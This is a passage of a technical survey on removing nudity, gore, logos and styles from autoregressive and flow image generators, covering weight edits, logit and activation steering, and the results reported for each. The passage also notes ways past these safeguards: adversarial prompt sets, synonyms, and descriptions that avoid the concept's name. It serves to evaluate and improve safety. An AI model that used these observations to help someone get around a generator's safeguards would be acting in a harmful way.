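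On the I2P prompts, VCE reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 269 to 46, compared with 187 for plain fine-tuning and 47 for a baseline called CRE. CRE (Causal Representation Editing) is a steering method for diffusion models that Dong and colleagues published in 2024, and it is unrelated to UCE and *CRCE*. Han and colleagues apply it to the outputs of LlamaGen's self-attention layers while the model predicts visual tokens. Female breasts accounted for 34 of the 47 detections with CRE, compared with 5 of the 46 with VCE. CRE had almost no effect on objects, and the erased class was still recognised in 94.9% of pictures on average.

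VCE needs only a generator that can make the pictures and a way to score their probability, so it doesn't depend on any special layer. Han and colleagues also ran it on Flux, where it lowered detections from 605 to 190, slightly fewer than EraseAnything's 199.

### Obliviate: negative guidance on a shared visual prefix

In June 2026, Shakibania and colleagues revisited ESD to find where adapting it to decoder-only generators fails. Their explanation starts from an unstated property of the original diffusion setting. The teacher predicts noise with and without "Coca-Cola" from the same noisy latent, so the difference between the two predictions comes from the prompt.

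A token-based generator doesn't guarantee that the predictions with and without the prompt are based on the same partial image. If the teacher generates a separate picture for each, the two have different visual prefixes. By position 300, one may be halfway through a can and the other halfway through a tree, so the difference between their logits mostly reflects the difference between those objects. According to Shakibania and colleagues, EAR builds its target from separate prefixes of this kind.

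Obliviate lets the teacher generate a complete picture $\hat x$ with the concept prompt $c$. It then feeds that same picture, token by token, to the teacher twice more, once with $c$ and once with the empty prompt. The target logits at position $k$ are

$$z_{\text{tgt}}^{(k)} = z_{\theta^*}(\hat x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[z_{\theta^*}(\hat x_{<k}, c) - z_{\theta^*}(\hat x_{<k}, \varnothing)\big].$$

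This is ESD's target with logits in place of noise predictions. The second prediction isn't truly unconditional, because the prefix already contains parts of the concept. This is useful because the two predictions then differ most at the tokens where the prompt is sustaining the concept. For example, given half a Coca-Cola can, the teacher continues the logo when it has the prompt, but tends to drift towards something more neutral without it.

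Suppose the codebook has three entries, and at some position the teacher's logits are (3, 1, 0) with the concept prompt and (1, 1, 0) without it. With $\eta = 2$ the target is

$$(1,1,0) - 2\,\big[(3,1,0) - (1,1,0)\big] = (1,1,0) - (4,0,0) = (-3,1,0).$$

A softmax turns the original logits into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the target logits into 0.01, 0.72 and 0.27. The first token's target probability is far below the 0.42 it has with an empty prompt, so the student learns to avoid that token rather than just ignore the word. The other two tokens keep their ratio of 2.7 to 1 because the prompt did not change their logits.

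The student, which sees the concept prompt and the same prefix, learns to match this target at every position:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{tgt}}^{(k)} \,\big\Vert\, p_\theta^{(k)}\big).$$

Training on the whole sequence takes little extra compute. Once the picture has been generated, a transformer can compute its predictions for all positions in one pass, since each prediction depends only on earlier positions. One picture from Liquid therefore provides 1,024 training signals, compared with one from ESD's random denoising step.

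In a demonstration of erasing the Coca-Cola logo from Liquid, separate prefixes degraded the model's images well before the logo disappeared. A shared prefix with single-token updates kept the images intact but had erased nothing after 40 steps, while a shared prefix with whole-sequence updates showed results within 20. The demonstration covers only one concept on one model, and Shakibania and colleagues give no ablation table for the shared prefix and whole-sequence updates across several concepts.

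*LOCUS* (Huang, 2026), a study of how Janus-Pro determines an object's properties, provides independent evidence for covering the whole sequence. Huang generated pictures from pairs of prompts such as "a red car" and "a blue car" and copied internal states from one run into the other. Replacing the states of the first 64 tokens almost never changed the car's colour, but replacing all 576 changed it at every layer tested.

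Position and number switched in half of the cases once the first 48 to 84 tokens were replaced, while colour, size and material required replacing roughly the first third of the sequence. The tests used few prompts, and copying states isn't the same as training. But a logo depends on both layout and colour, so a loss applied only to the early tokens would probably miss part of it.

### What the divergence adds

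Shakibania and colleagues also compared their loss with cross-entropy, which trains the student towards a single target token instead of a distribution. For the worked token, the student starts with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Their divergence loss lowers the first logit and raises the other two, moving their probabilities towards 0.72 and 0.27. Cross-entropy on the most likely target token raises only the second logit and slightly lowers the third, although the third is an equally valid alternative to the logo.

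The two losses differ more at positions unrelated to the concept. If the teacher's logits are (1, 1, 0) with and without the prompt, the target equals the teacher's own prediction, so the divergence is zero and the student doesn't change. Cross-entropy is still 0.86 and pushes the student to favour one of two equally likely tokens. These unnecessary updates accumulate because most tokens in a picture of a can on a picnic table show grass, wood or sky.

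(If training draws each target token at random from the target distribution, the two losses push in the same direction on average and cross-entropy is only noisier. The paper's definition allows either choice.)

The measurements are consistent with this account. On Liquid, cross-entropy erased nudity almost as well as the divergence. Detection rates were 4.8% with cross-entropy and 3.7% with the divergence on one prompt set, and 4.7% and 5.3% on another. But FID was 23.2 with cross-entropy and 15.4 with the divergence, compared with 14.2 for the unmodified model. The main benefit of the divergence is therefore that it better preserves what erasure should leave unchanged.

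That helps explain an apparent contradiction with Infinity, where Zhong and colleagues found that using the divergence as the erasure loss ruined the model. S-VARE has separate losses for erasure and preservation, and the divergence is its preservation loss. Obliviate uses the divergence as its only loss, both to preserve the picture at most positions and to erase at a few. Both methods therefore use the divergence to preserve the parts that shouldn't change. The swap on Infinity used cross-entropy for preservation instead, which may have caused the damage.

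The tokens also differ, since each Infinity digit has only two possible values and rounding the teacher's prediction discards only its confidence. Each Liquid token is one of 8,192, many of them visually interchangeable, so a single hard target discards all the alternatives. Infinity also tolerates some wrong digits. Training Infinity with the divergence in both roles would show which of these explanations matters most.

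### What Obliviate removed

The table compares only methods that change the weights. Every figure except FID is a detection rate, and the first three detection rates are for nudity. T2I-RiskyPrompt is a set of prompts checked by people. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell contain prompts built to get around safeguards. The FID figures are for the nudity edit.

| Model | Method | T2I-RiskyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Gore | Coca-Cola logo | FID |
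|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Unmodified | 45.8% | 91.6% | 20.3% | 87.7% | 94.6% | 14.2 |
| Liquid | Supervised fine-tuning | 27.3% | 45.3% | 16.2% | 79.5% | 14.2% | 14.6 |
| Liquid | Obliviate | 3.7% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 39.1% | 5.2% | 15.4 |
| Emu3-Gen | Unmodified | 45.9% | 82.1% | 23.8% | 86.9% | 98.7% | 12.1 |
| Emu3-Gen | Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0% | 61.1% | 13.5% | 76.7% | 64.0% | 12.8 |
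| Emu3-Gen | Obliviate | 5.0% | 11.6% | 1.3% | 56.8% | 4.1% | 15.3 |
| Janus-Pro | Unmodified | 62.1% | 55.8% | 18.7% | 94.7% | 87.8% | 12.4 |
| Janus-Pro | Supervised fine-tuning | 45.7% | 51.0% | 14.6% | 86.2% | 32.2% | 11.9 |
| Janus-Pro | EAR | 28.3% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 88.1% | 85.6% | 31.6 |
| Janus-Pro | Obliviate | 18.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% | 12.3 |

Nudity and logos mostly disappeared but gore did not, and on Janus-Pro more than three quarters of the gore prompts still produced pictures that the classifier flagged. Some of the smallest percentages represent very few pictures. The Ring-A-Bell rates are almost all multiples of 1/95, which suggests a set of 95 prompts. If so, 1.1% is one picture, and EAR and Obliviate differ by ten pictures. The logo test has 556 prompts, so 0.2% is also one picture.

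Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest baseline. Shakibania and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary prompts, inserted the unwanted concept at a random place in each, and trained the model to output the image for the original prompt. This resembles the noise-based version of concept ablation that Kumari and colleagues tried on Stable Diffusion and then abandoned.

It barely affected image quality and removed most Coca-Cola logos from Liquid's images, but nearly half of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, which evoke nudity indirectly, still worked on that model. The training had only covered prompts that contained the concept's name. For Van Gogh's style on Emu3-Gen, supervised fine-tuning slightly outperformed Obliviate. It is a reasonable first attempt when the target has a distinctive name and nobody is trying to get around the edit.

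Obliviate requires tuning for each model. The guidance strength for nudity was 1 on Emu3-Gen, 2 on Liquid and 10 on Janus-Pro, and the number of training steps ranged from 30 to 1,000. Shakibania and colleagues describe precise tuning as non-critical, and Liquid tolerated strengths from 1 to 4, but the other two models were more sensitive. On Emu3-Gen, going from 1 to 2 raised FID from 15.3 to 25.6. On Janus-Pro, a strength of 1 left a detection rate of 33.5% on T2I-RiskyPrompt instead of 18.1%.

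### EAR in other hands

The retest of EAR on Janus-Pro used the public weights for nudity and newly trained ones for gore and logos. It confirmed both parts of the original nudity result: EAR removed much of the nudity, including nearly all of it on MMA-Diffusion, and more than doubled FID. Shakibania and colleagues observed that EAR's images for ordinary prompts had become structurally alike and often no longer matched the prompts.

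EAR barely reduced gore or logos. Its window length has to be chosen for each concept, so the newly trained versions may not show its best performance. In the same retest, EAR nearly matched supervised fine-tuning on Van Gogh's style, which its developers had tuned it for.

Jiang and colleagues found the same damage outside the decoder-only family. They ran EAR on Infinity and on HunyuanImage-3.0, which they treat as a next-scale generator. On HunyuanImage-3.0, EAR cut nudity detections from 652 to 239 but raised FID from 26.4 to 88.5. ESD, adapted with a neutral prefix, left 326 detections but raised FID only to 29.1. Three research groups, including EAR's own developers, have found high image damage from EAR across three models.

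### Did ESD's principle carry over?

EAR and Obliviate both start from ESD's subtraction, and both ran on Janus-Pro, so the large difference between their results reflects how the researchers ported ESD more than it reflects negative guidance itself. Negative guidance requires two predictions about the same unfinished picture, but not noise vectors, a U-Net or cross-attention. A decoder-only generator can make both predictions from a shared prefix.

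The comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the two methods also differ in the layers they train, the data they use and the loss. The figures for Obliviate also come from its own developers. Shakibania and colleagues leave testing against attacks tailored to the edited model for future work, and they report that erasure weakens when they remove several concepts at once.

The missed synonym also looks like a fault of the first port. Fan and colleagues concluded that one word is not enough to erase a concept from a language-model backbone. But when Shakibania and colleagues gave Obliviate only the word "nudity", the average detection rate on Janus-Pro across their four nudity tests fell from 37.7% to 8.2%. A longer prompt that also listed pornography, naked bodies and exposed genitals lowered it to 6.3%. Emu3-Gen did need the longer prompt. Its detection rate was 27.8%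 with the single word and 4.8% with the list.

For Coca-Cola, by contrast, a more detailed training prompt weakened the edit. Training with "Coca-Cola logo" left 4.1% of logos on Emu3-Gen, while a longer prompt that named the brand and described its white calligraphic lettering and red background left 91.2%. The original test prompts for logos all contain the brand name, as do the published examples of the added ones, so the near-zero rates are evidence only about requests that name Coca-Cola. A user who asks for a red can with white handwritten script might still get something close to the logo.

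Erasing a concept from image generation could also impair image understanding when both use the same weights. ESD-x could confine its changes to the layers through which the prompt enters, but Obliviate adds LoRA matrices throughout the transformer, which in Liquid and Janus-Pro also answers questions about photographs. Shakibania and colleagues checked this ability on Janus-Pro after erasing up to five object classes, using POPE, a test of whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there. The score was 87.8 before erasure and stayed between 87.5 and 87.6 afterwards. This suggests that general image understanding remains largely intact, but it doesn't show whether a model that can no longer draw a parachute still recognises one in a photograph.

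## Steering generation without changing the weights

Operators can also steer a token-based generator during generation, without changing its weights, by adjusting its logits or its activations. Logits are the scores from which the sampler draws each visual token. Steering them is easy to port because it requires only extra predictions with other prompts, but it left more of the concept in place than Obliviate did. Activations are the internal vectors that pass from layer to layer, and steering them requires knowing how the model represents the concept. This has worked well on Infinity and unevenly on LlamaGen.

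### Negative prompts on logits

Negative prompting carries over to logits directly. For a user's prompt $p$ and a concept prompt $c$, Shakibania and colleagues compute the logits at position $k$ as

$$z_{\text{NP}} = z(x_{<k}, c) + s\,\big[z(x_{<k}, p) - z(x_{<k}, c)\big],$$

where $s$ is the guidance scale and $c$ takes the place of the empty prompt. This costs nothing extra, because ordinary guidance already runs the transformer twice per token. Both runs also read the same visual prefix, so the mismatch that Shakibania and colleagues blame for EAR's damage can't occur.

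Negative prompting is better at suppressing a concept that the user didn't request than one that the user names. As a simplification, suppose that "Coca-Cola logo" adds $b$ to the empty-prompt logits and the rest of the user's prompt adds $a$. For "a Coca-Cola can on a picnic table", ordinary guidance gives $z_\varnothing + sa + sb$, while negative prompting gives $z_\varnothing + sa + b$, so the logo's contribution is no longer amplified but is still present. If the prompt mentions only the picnic table, negative prompting gives $z_\varnothing + sa - (s-1)b$, which pushes strongly away from the logo.

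In the three-token example from the previous section, the user's prompt and "Coca-Cola logo" might both give logits of (3, 1, 0) in the middle of the can, where the picnic table has little influence. The empty prompt gives (1, 1, 0). At $s = 5$, ordinary guidance raises the logo token's probability above 99.9%. Negative prompting brings the logits back to (3, 1, 0), which still gives the logo token a probability of 84%, compared with 1% in Obliviate's training target.

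### SLD without warm-up and momentum

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), described earlier, adds a third prediction and steers only the elements that the user's prompt appears to push towards the concept. Shakibania and colleagues adapted it to logits by comparing the two prompts for every entry in the codebook:

$$d = z(p) - z(c), \qquad \mu = \begin{cases}\min(s_S\,|d|,\,1) & \text{if } d < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

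$$z_{\text{SLD}} = z_\varnothing + s_g\,\big[z(p) - z_\varnothing - \mu\,(z(c) - z_\varnothing)\big].$$

The autoregressive version of SLD omits the warm-up period, which would leave the top of the picture unsteered. It also omits the momentum term, which needs repeated steps on the same element, because a token-based generator generates each token only once.

The other settings also had to change, because logits differ by much larger amounts than noise predictions do. After trying more than 100 combinations, Shakibania and colleagues chose a scale of $s_S = 3$ and a threshold of $\lambda = 1$. The original recommendations were a scale of 100 to 3,000 and a threshold of at most 0.03.

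The adapted rule fails to suppress the concept where nothing else in the prompt has any influence. In the simplified model above, $d$ equals $a$, the influence of everything in the prompt except the concept. In the middle of the can, only the concept matters, so $d$ and $\mu$ are both zero and the logo keeps its full guidance. The original rule also fails when $d$ is zero, but at a scale of 1,000 a difference of 0.001 is enough for full strength, whereas a scale of 3 requires a difference of a third.

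A second weakness of the adapted SLD rule is that it compares differences between raw logits with a fixed threshold. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the rule's result. If the user's prompt raised every logit by 2, most tokens could cross the threshold and escape steering, even though the probabilities were the same. Negative prompting doesn't have this problem because it treats all tokens alike. Anyone porting SLD could avoid it by comparing log-probabilities instead.

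All figures in the table except FID are detection rates. The first four result columns concern nudity, and FID is for the nudity setting.

| Model | Steering | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Gore | Coca-Cola logo | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | None | 45.8% | 17.8% | 91.6% | 20.3% | 87.7% | 94.6% | 14.2 |
| Liquid | Negative prompt | 17.7% | 7.7% | 35.8% | 7.6% | 66.2% | 73.6% | 16.2 |
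| Liquid | Adapted SLD | 25.2% | 6.7% | 59.0% | 7.3% | 76.6% | 84.4% | 15.1 |
| Emu3-Gen | None | 45.9% | 7.7% | 82.1% | 23.8% | 86.9% | 98.7% | 12.1 |
| Emu3-Gen | Negative prompt | 10.3% | 3.4% | 24.2% | 3.2% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 15.8 |
| Emu3-Gen | Adapted SLD | 20.4% | 2.6% | 48.4% | 5.3% | 62.9% | 91.4% | 15.1 |
| Janus-Pro | None | 62.1% | 14.4% | 55.8% | 18.7% | 94.7% | 87.8% | 12.4 |
| Janus-Pro | Negative prompt | 18.5% | 10.7% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 90.9% | 63.3% | 13.7 |
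| Janus-Pro | Adapted SLD | 50.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% | 5.7% | 85.0% | 59.4% | 18.3 |

Negative prompting more than halved nudity in eleven of the twelve tests. Obliviate did better in all twelve, but only narrowly on Janus-Pro's T2I-RiskyPrompt test (18.5% to 18.1%). Negative prompting is therefore a serious baseline for an operator who controls the sampler, especially as it takes one line of code.

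The simpler method usually beat the more elaborate one. Adapted SLD was clearly weaker on T2I-RiskyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell, and on Janus-Pro it made nudity on the I2P prompts more common, raising the rate from 14.4% to 20.3%. Shakibania and colleagues don't explain the increase. They used the same scale and threshold on all three models, and the problem with raw logits is one reason why settings that suit Liquid might misfire on Janus-Pro. (The FID and CLIP scores for adapted SLD on Liquid and Emu3-Gen agree to the second decimal, so one pair is probably a copying error.)

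Both methods suppressed logos less than nudity, as the simplified model predicts for prompts that name the concept. But the result depends on which models judge the images. Shakibania and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, as a second judge. It found the logo in 30.6% of Liquid's negatively prompted images, compared with 73.6% for the vote among open models. Gemini found the logo in 74.8% of the unmodified model's images, so its relative reduction was 59%, compared with 22% for the open models' vote. One possible reason is that the logo survives in a vaguer form that a strict judge doesn't count.

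Negative prompting was similarly weak at removing styles. On Liquid, it barely changed how well images matched a description of Van Gogh's style (24.5 before, 24.4 after), yet FID rose from 14.2 to 18.3. On Emu3-Gen, the same score fell from 27.3 to 23.6.

### Why did SLD do worse on LlamaGen?

Han and colleagues had already tried SLD on LlamaGen and judged it ineffective. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's detections fell only from 269 to 233. SLD had almost no effect on artists' styles, and the match with the unwanted style rose slightly for Andy Warhol and Rembrandt.

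When used to erase objects, the steering apparently destroyed the whole picture instead of removing only the target. CLIP recognised the erased object in an average of 20.1% of pictures and the objects that should have remained in 19.8%, both at the level of chance.

Han and colleagues attribute SLD's poor performance on autoregressive models to the architecture. A diffusion model has a latent for the whole image, into which SLD can inject safety information, while an autoregressive model's token covers only a small patch and can't absorb it. That can't be the whole explanation, because negative prompting on Liquid also works one token at a time and removed most of the nudity.

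The settings are a more likely cause. Han and colleagues state in their appendix that they applied SLD to the output logits of each image token and left all other settings unchanged. With the original scale and threshold, a tiny difference in logits can mean that one token gets full steering while a visually interchangeable one gets none. If they kept momentum too, corrections meant for one patch carried over to the next. This would explain the ruined objects but not the nearly untouched styles, so the settings may also have differed between tasks. It is unclear exactly what they steered, because in the main text they describe intervening on the final layer's "latent outputs" rather than its logits.

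The two studies also used different generators and measured nudity differently. One counted exposed body parts, and the other calculated the share of pictures that contained any. The LlamaGen results are good evidence that SLD's diffusion settings don't transfer, but weak evidence that its principle fails to transfer.

### Steering Fields: adding a replacement

Negative prompting specifies what to avoid but not what should appear instead. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, add a replacement. Their method works on flow-matching models and predicts three velocities for the same noisy latent: $v_{\text{src}}$ for the user's prompt, $v_{\text{away}}$ for the unwanted concept and $v_{\text{tar}}$ for the replacement, such as "clothed" for "nude". At every step it looks for the velocity $v$ that minimises

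$$\lVert v - v_{\text{src}}\rVert^2 + \mu\,\lVert v - v_{\text{tar}}\rVert^2 - \lambda\,\lVert v - v_{\text{away}}\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v^* = \frac{v_{\text{src}} + \mu\,v_{\text{tar}} - \lambda\,v_{\text{away}}}{1 + \mu - \lambda},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Without a replacement, $\mu = 0$ and the formula becomes $v_{\text{away}} + s\,(v_{\text{src}} - v_{\text{away}})$ with $s = 1/(1-\lambda)$. This is negative prompting, with $\lambda = 0.8$ corresponding to a guidance scale of 5. The attraction to the replacement is what the method adds.

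Facchiano and colleagues tested 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts with 64 random seeds each. On FLUX.1, the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity fell from 70.7% to 37.3%, compared with 41.9% for ESD, 63.0% for EraseAnything and 72.3% for UCE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 47.3% to 29.0%. CLIP scores on ordinary prompts stayed the same. The developers chose the steering strengths by hand.

The tests cover only these two generators, both flow-matching models. Facchiano and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, by which they mean it works on any flow model, whatever its architecture. Their formula would also make sense for logits. It has no threshold, so adding a constant to the logits would do no harm. The attraction term might help with requests that name the concept, where negative prompting is weakest.

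The other advantage they stress is that their method recomputes the steering direction from the current latent, while the methods they criticise add the same vector at every step. This would matter less for a token-based generator, because steering its logits already means recomputing the direction as the model makes new predictions for each token.

### Two activation edits on LlamaGen

A run-time edit can act on the prompt's positions alone, unlike UCE's edit to the weights. Han and colleagues tested this with AdaVD, a diffusion method that removes the part of a value vector that points along the unwanted concept. They applied it to LlamaGen's self-attention keys and values while the model processed the prompt. Visual tokens then attend to the altered keys and values in the usual way.

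The edit was imprecise. Averaged over five artists, the match with the erased style fell from 26.3 to 22.1, but the match between other artists' pictures and their own prompts fell further, from 27.6 to 22.0. For objects, CLIP still recognised the erased class in 45.4% of pictures and the other classes in only 56.4%. Confining the edit to the prompt's positions evidently isn't enough to make it precise, since the values there also carry information needed for the picture. Han and colleagues don't report a nudity result for AdaVD.

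CRE, the other activation method in their comparison, worked far better on nudity than on objects, but it's unclear where they applied it. The main text describes the edit at the image tokens, while the appendix describes it at the prompt, so anyone repeating the nudity result would have to try both.

### From a mean difference to Conditioned Activation Transport

A common way to find a steering direction is to collect activations for unsafe prompts and for safe ones, and subtract the averages:

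$$v = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

During generation, the operator adds $v$ to an activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$. This takes almost no extra computation, but it moves every activation the same way, including those for harmless prompts. Also, $v$ depends only on the average safe and unsafe activations, so if unsafe activations form a wide oval and safe ones a tall oval around the same centre, $v$ is zero and the method does nothing.

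Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) address both problems with Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT). They tested it on Infinity and on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer that processes text and image tokens in one stream. Because they used the same method on both, the study directly tests how well activation steering carries over between the two models.

CAT needs pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 100 pairs for each of 23 types of harmful content, from nudity to counterfeiting. One pair describes a spiderweb tattoo on someone's elbow, with and without a swastika in the centre. A filter then kept only pairs whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The more similar the prompts are, the more likely the difference in activations is to reflect the harmful element rather than a change of scene.

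At each steered layer, CAT averages the activations over all tokens to get $\bar z$ and adds the same correction to every token:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,C(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z) - \bar z\big).$$

$T$ is the nonlinear map, a small neural network with one hidden layer that proposes where the average should move. It starts out as the identity, so that steering changes nothing before training. For a pair of activations $z_u$ (unsafe) and $z_s$ (safe), training minimises

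$$\lVert z_s - T(z_u)\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert z_s - T(z_s)\rVert.$$

The first term trains the map to move unsafe activations to their safe counterparts. The second penalises any change to activations that are already safe, so the map partly learns when to leave an image unchanged.

The gate $C$ makes that decision explicitly. It is 1 when $\bar z$ looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. An older design opens the gate when every component lies within the range typical of unsafe examples, which amounts to drawing a box around them. Chrabąszcz and colleagues propose tighter shapes, including an ellipsoid that follows how the components vary together:

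$$C(\bar z) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad (\bar z - \mu_u)^\top \hat\Sigma_u^{-1} (\bar z - \mu_u) \le \eta.$$

Here $\mu_u$ is the average unsafe activation, $\hat\Sigma_u$ is the estimated covariance, and $\eta$ is a cut-off that includes, for example, 95% of the unsafe examples.

They steered the second half of the layers in both the text encoder and the image backbone, because steering early layers ruined the images. The table shows the configuration they selected for each method. "Flagged" is the share of images from unsafe prompts that ShieldGemma 2, a Google safety classifier, labeled unsafe. The CLIP score is measured on ordinary captions, where the unsteered models score about a third. Linear-ACT rescales and shifts each activation component separately, while the affine map can also mix components.

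| Steering | Infinity, flagged | Infinity, CLIP score | Z-Image, flagged | Z-Image, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 0.33 | 33.9% | 0.35 |
| Mean difference | 12.2% | 0.32 | 9.6% | 0.34 |
| Linear-ACT | 2.6% | 0.16 | 2.6% | 0.22 |
| Affine map | 3.5% | 0.10 | 8.7% | 0.25 |
| CAT | 4.8% | 0.32 | 7.0% | 0.33 |

CAT best balanced safety and image quality on both models. Linear-ACT and the affine map look safer on Infinity only because they ruined the images. The plain mean difference also did surprisingly well. The test set holds 230 of the 2,300 pairs, so CAT's advantage on Z-Image amounts to 16 flagged images instead of 22. The gap is larger on Infinity, with 11 flagged images instead of 28.

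The gates contributed less than the method's name suggests. The basic method carried over between the two architectures, but the best Z-Image run used no gate, and the best Infinity run used the older box. Compared with no gate, the box raised the CLIP score on Infinity from 0.18 to 0.32 but lowered it on Z-Image from 0.33 to 0.23. The ellipsoid left 34.8% of Z-Image's pictures flagged whichever map Chrabąszcz and colleagues combined it with. That is slightly above the unsteered rate, so the ellipsoid probably hardly ever opened.

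CAT was also less convincing when trained and tested on sexual content alone. On Infinity, it reduced flagged images from 41.5% to 9.8%, but the CLIP score fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Steering with the mean difference left 19.5% flagged with no loss in CLIP score. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 41 prompts, in which case the two methods would differ by four flagged images.

### Steering the text encoder, the image backbone or both

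Chrabąszcz and colleagues also applied CAT to one part of each model at a time. The figures are again the share of flagged images.

| Where CAT acts | Infinity | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 31.7% | 33.9% |
| Text encoder | 30.4% | 2.2% |
| Image backbone | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| Both | 4.8% | 7.0% |

The paper concludes that robust safety requires steering both parts. This fits its result for Infinity, where steering either part alone achieved nothing, but contradicts its result for Z-Image, where steering only the text encoder reduced flagged images from 16 to 5 and lowered the CLIP score by only 0.01.

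The Infinity result is puzzling because the prompt's influence passes through the text encoder before it reaches the cross-attention layers or the starting vector, so a thorough change there should have affected the picture. Chrabąszcz and colleagues kept the gate and strength from the combined setting, and steering the text encoder might work better with its own settings. Until someone tests that, success in steering a diffusion model's text encoder is weak evidence that the same approach will work on Infinity.

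Applying CAT to a decoder-only generator such as Liquid would raise further questions. Liquid has no separate text encoder to steer, only the prompt's positions within its shared transformer. It also generates one visual token at a time, so the average over image tokens covers very little of the picture at first. A gate that opens late can still change the whole latent in Z-Image, but in Liquid it would leave the tokens already generated unchanged. An operator would then have to restart the image or accept unsafe content in its upper part.

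### Borrowing a safety direction from a language model

Finding a steering direction usually requires running unsafe prompts through the generator. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tried to find the direction in a separate language model and transfer it to the generator using only harmless text.

They took 1,000 pairs from Chrabąszcz and colleagues' dataset and computed the mean difference $v_s$ in the last layer of Llama 3.1, Mistral or Qwen3.5. They then passed about 27,000 harmless texts, such as encyclopaedia passages and photo captions, through both the language model and the image generator's text encoder. From these they fitted a map $M$ between the two sets of activations, and used it to translate the direction:

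$$v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{M v_s}{\lVert M v_s\rVert}.$$

The map sets the vector's direction, and the factor $\beta$, the ratio of typical activation sizes in the two models, sets its length. Without $\beta$, steering was weaker and less stable. During generation, the method adds $\alpha v_t$ to every text position.

They compared several kinds of map, including a rotation, which preserves angles as far as possible, and ridge regression, which may also stretch some directions and shrink others. The table gives the share of I2P prompts whose image NudeNet or Q16 flagged, followed by FID. All transferred vectors here come from Llama 3.1. "Own direction" is a mean difference computed with unsafe prompts in the generator's own text encoder.

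| Vector added to the text encoder | FLUX.1 schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7%, FID 29.2 | 38.4%, FID 31.5 | 30.4%, FID 31.7 |
| Random vector | 28.1%, FID 31.8 | 22.2%, FID 42.1 | 17.1%, FID 45.8 |
| Own direction | 8.5%, FID 35.3 | 16.3%, FID 34.6 | 9.1%, FID 42.1 |
| Transferred by rotation | 3.8%, FID 34.4 | 8.7%, FID 43.1 | 0.2%, FID 73.5 |
| Transferred by ridge regression | 11.0%, FID 35.5 | 17.1%, FID 33.9 | 10.5%, FID 42.2 |

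The ridge results are the best evidence that the direction transfers, because they nearly match the generator's own direction in safety and image quality. The rotation's lower rates are less convincing because, on Z-Image-Turbo, it removed almost all flagged images but more than doubled FID.

The random vector, used as a control, did little on FLUX.1 schnell but removed over 40% of the flagged images on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. Part of any reduction on those two models therefore comes simply from disturbing the text encoder. On Z-Image-Turbo, the share of images flagged fell from 30.4% to 17.1% with the random vector and to 10.5% with the ridge vector, which also did less damage. The direction of the vector therefore matters, but it accounts for only part of the ridge vector's reduction.

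Poppi and colleagues also built a vector from the names of the six harm categories, without prompt pairs. It halved the rate on FLUX.1 schnell, to 14.9%, but barely helped on Z-Image-Turbo and slightly raised the rate on Qwen-Image. These results, like UCE's difficulties on Infinity, suggest that the name of a concept can be a poor guide to how a text encoder represents it in full sentences.

All the image generators in this study are diffusion or flow-matching models with a separate text encoder, and Poppi and colleagues steered only that encoder. The study shows that language models and these text encoders represent harmful content in related ways, but not that the same intervention would work on a token-based generator.

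Infinity is the easiest next test, since its Flan-T5 encoder is closely related to the T5 encoder steered in FLUX.1. But CAT failed when it steered only Infinity's text encoder, which is a reason for caution. Liquid is a more interesting case because it extends Gemma, a Google language model, with visual tokens. A steering direction found in Gemma might work at Liquid's prompt positions with little change, unless training on images has changed how the model represents harmful content.

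## Checking whether a concept has been removed

A low detection rate after erasure or steering may mean that the model can no longer produce the concept. It may also mean that the model could not interpret the prompts, that it no longer makes recognisable pictures, or that the detector missed the concept when it was present. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to run several kinds of prompt on both the modified and unmodified models.

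### Direct prompts and synonyms

The easiest test to pass uses new prompts that contain the same word as the training prompts. If the concept still appears, the edit has failed and harder tests aren't needed yet. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4o to write such prompts for Infinity, which generated nudity for 53% of them before S-VARE's edit and 3% afterwards.

How much this test can show depends on how often the classifier recognised the concept before the edit. When Zhong and colleagues erased golf balls, the recognition rate fell from 100% to 2.1%. For English springers, a breed of dog, it fell from 16.4% to zero, and for French horns from 20.6% to zero. The golf-ball result is stronger evidence of erasure than the two zeros, because the unmodified model seldom produced anything that the classifier recognised as a springer or a horn.

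Testing with synonyms would expose an edit that stops one word from producing a concept but lets other wording still produce it. The first port of ESD to Janus-Pro failed in this way. Zhong and colleagues trained S-VARE only on the word "naked". They show sample images for synonyms but don't report how often those synonyms still produce nudity. A useful test would keep the synonyms out of the training prompts and give a separate rate for each, since an average over ten words can hide one that produces the concept every time.

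*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in a model whose refusal training used only text. The model refused prompts that used the common name of an unsafe concept, but drew the concept when a prompt used an unrelated expression for it. This isn't a result about erasure, since refusal training teaches a model to decline rather than to forget, but a tester who tried only the common name would have missed the failure.

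### Indirect prompts and the silhouette picture

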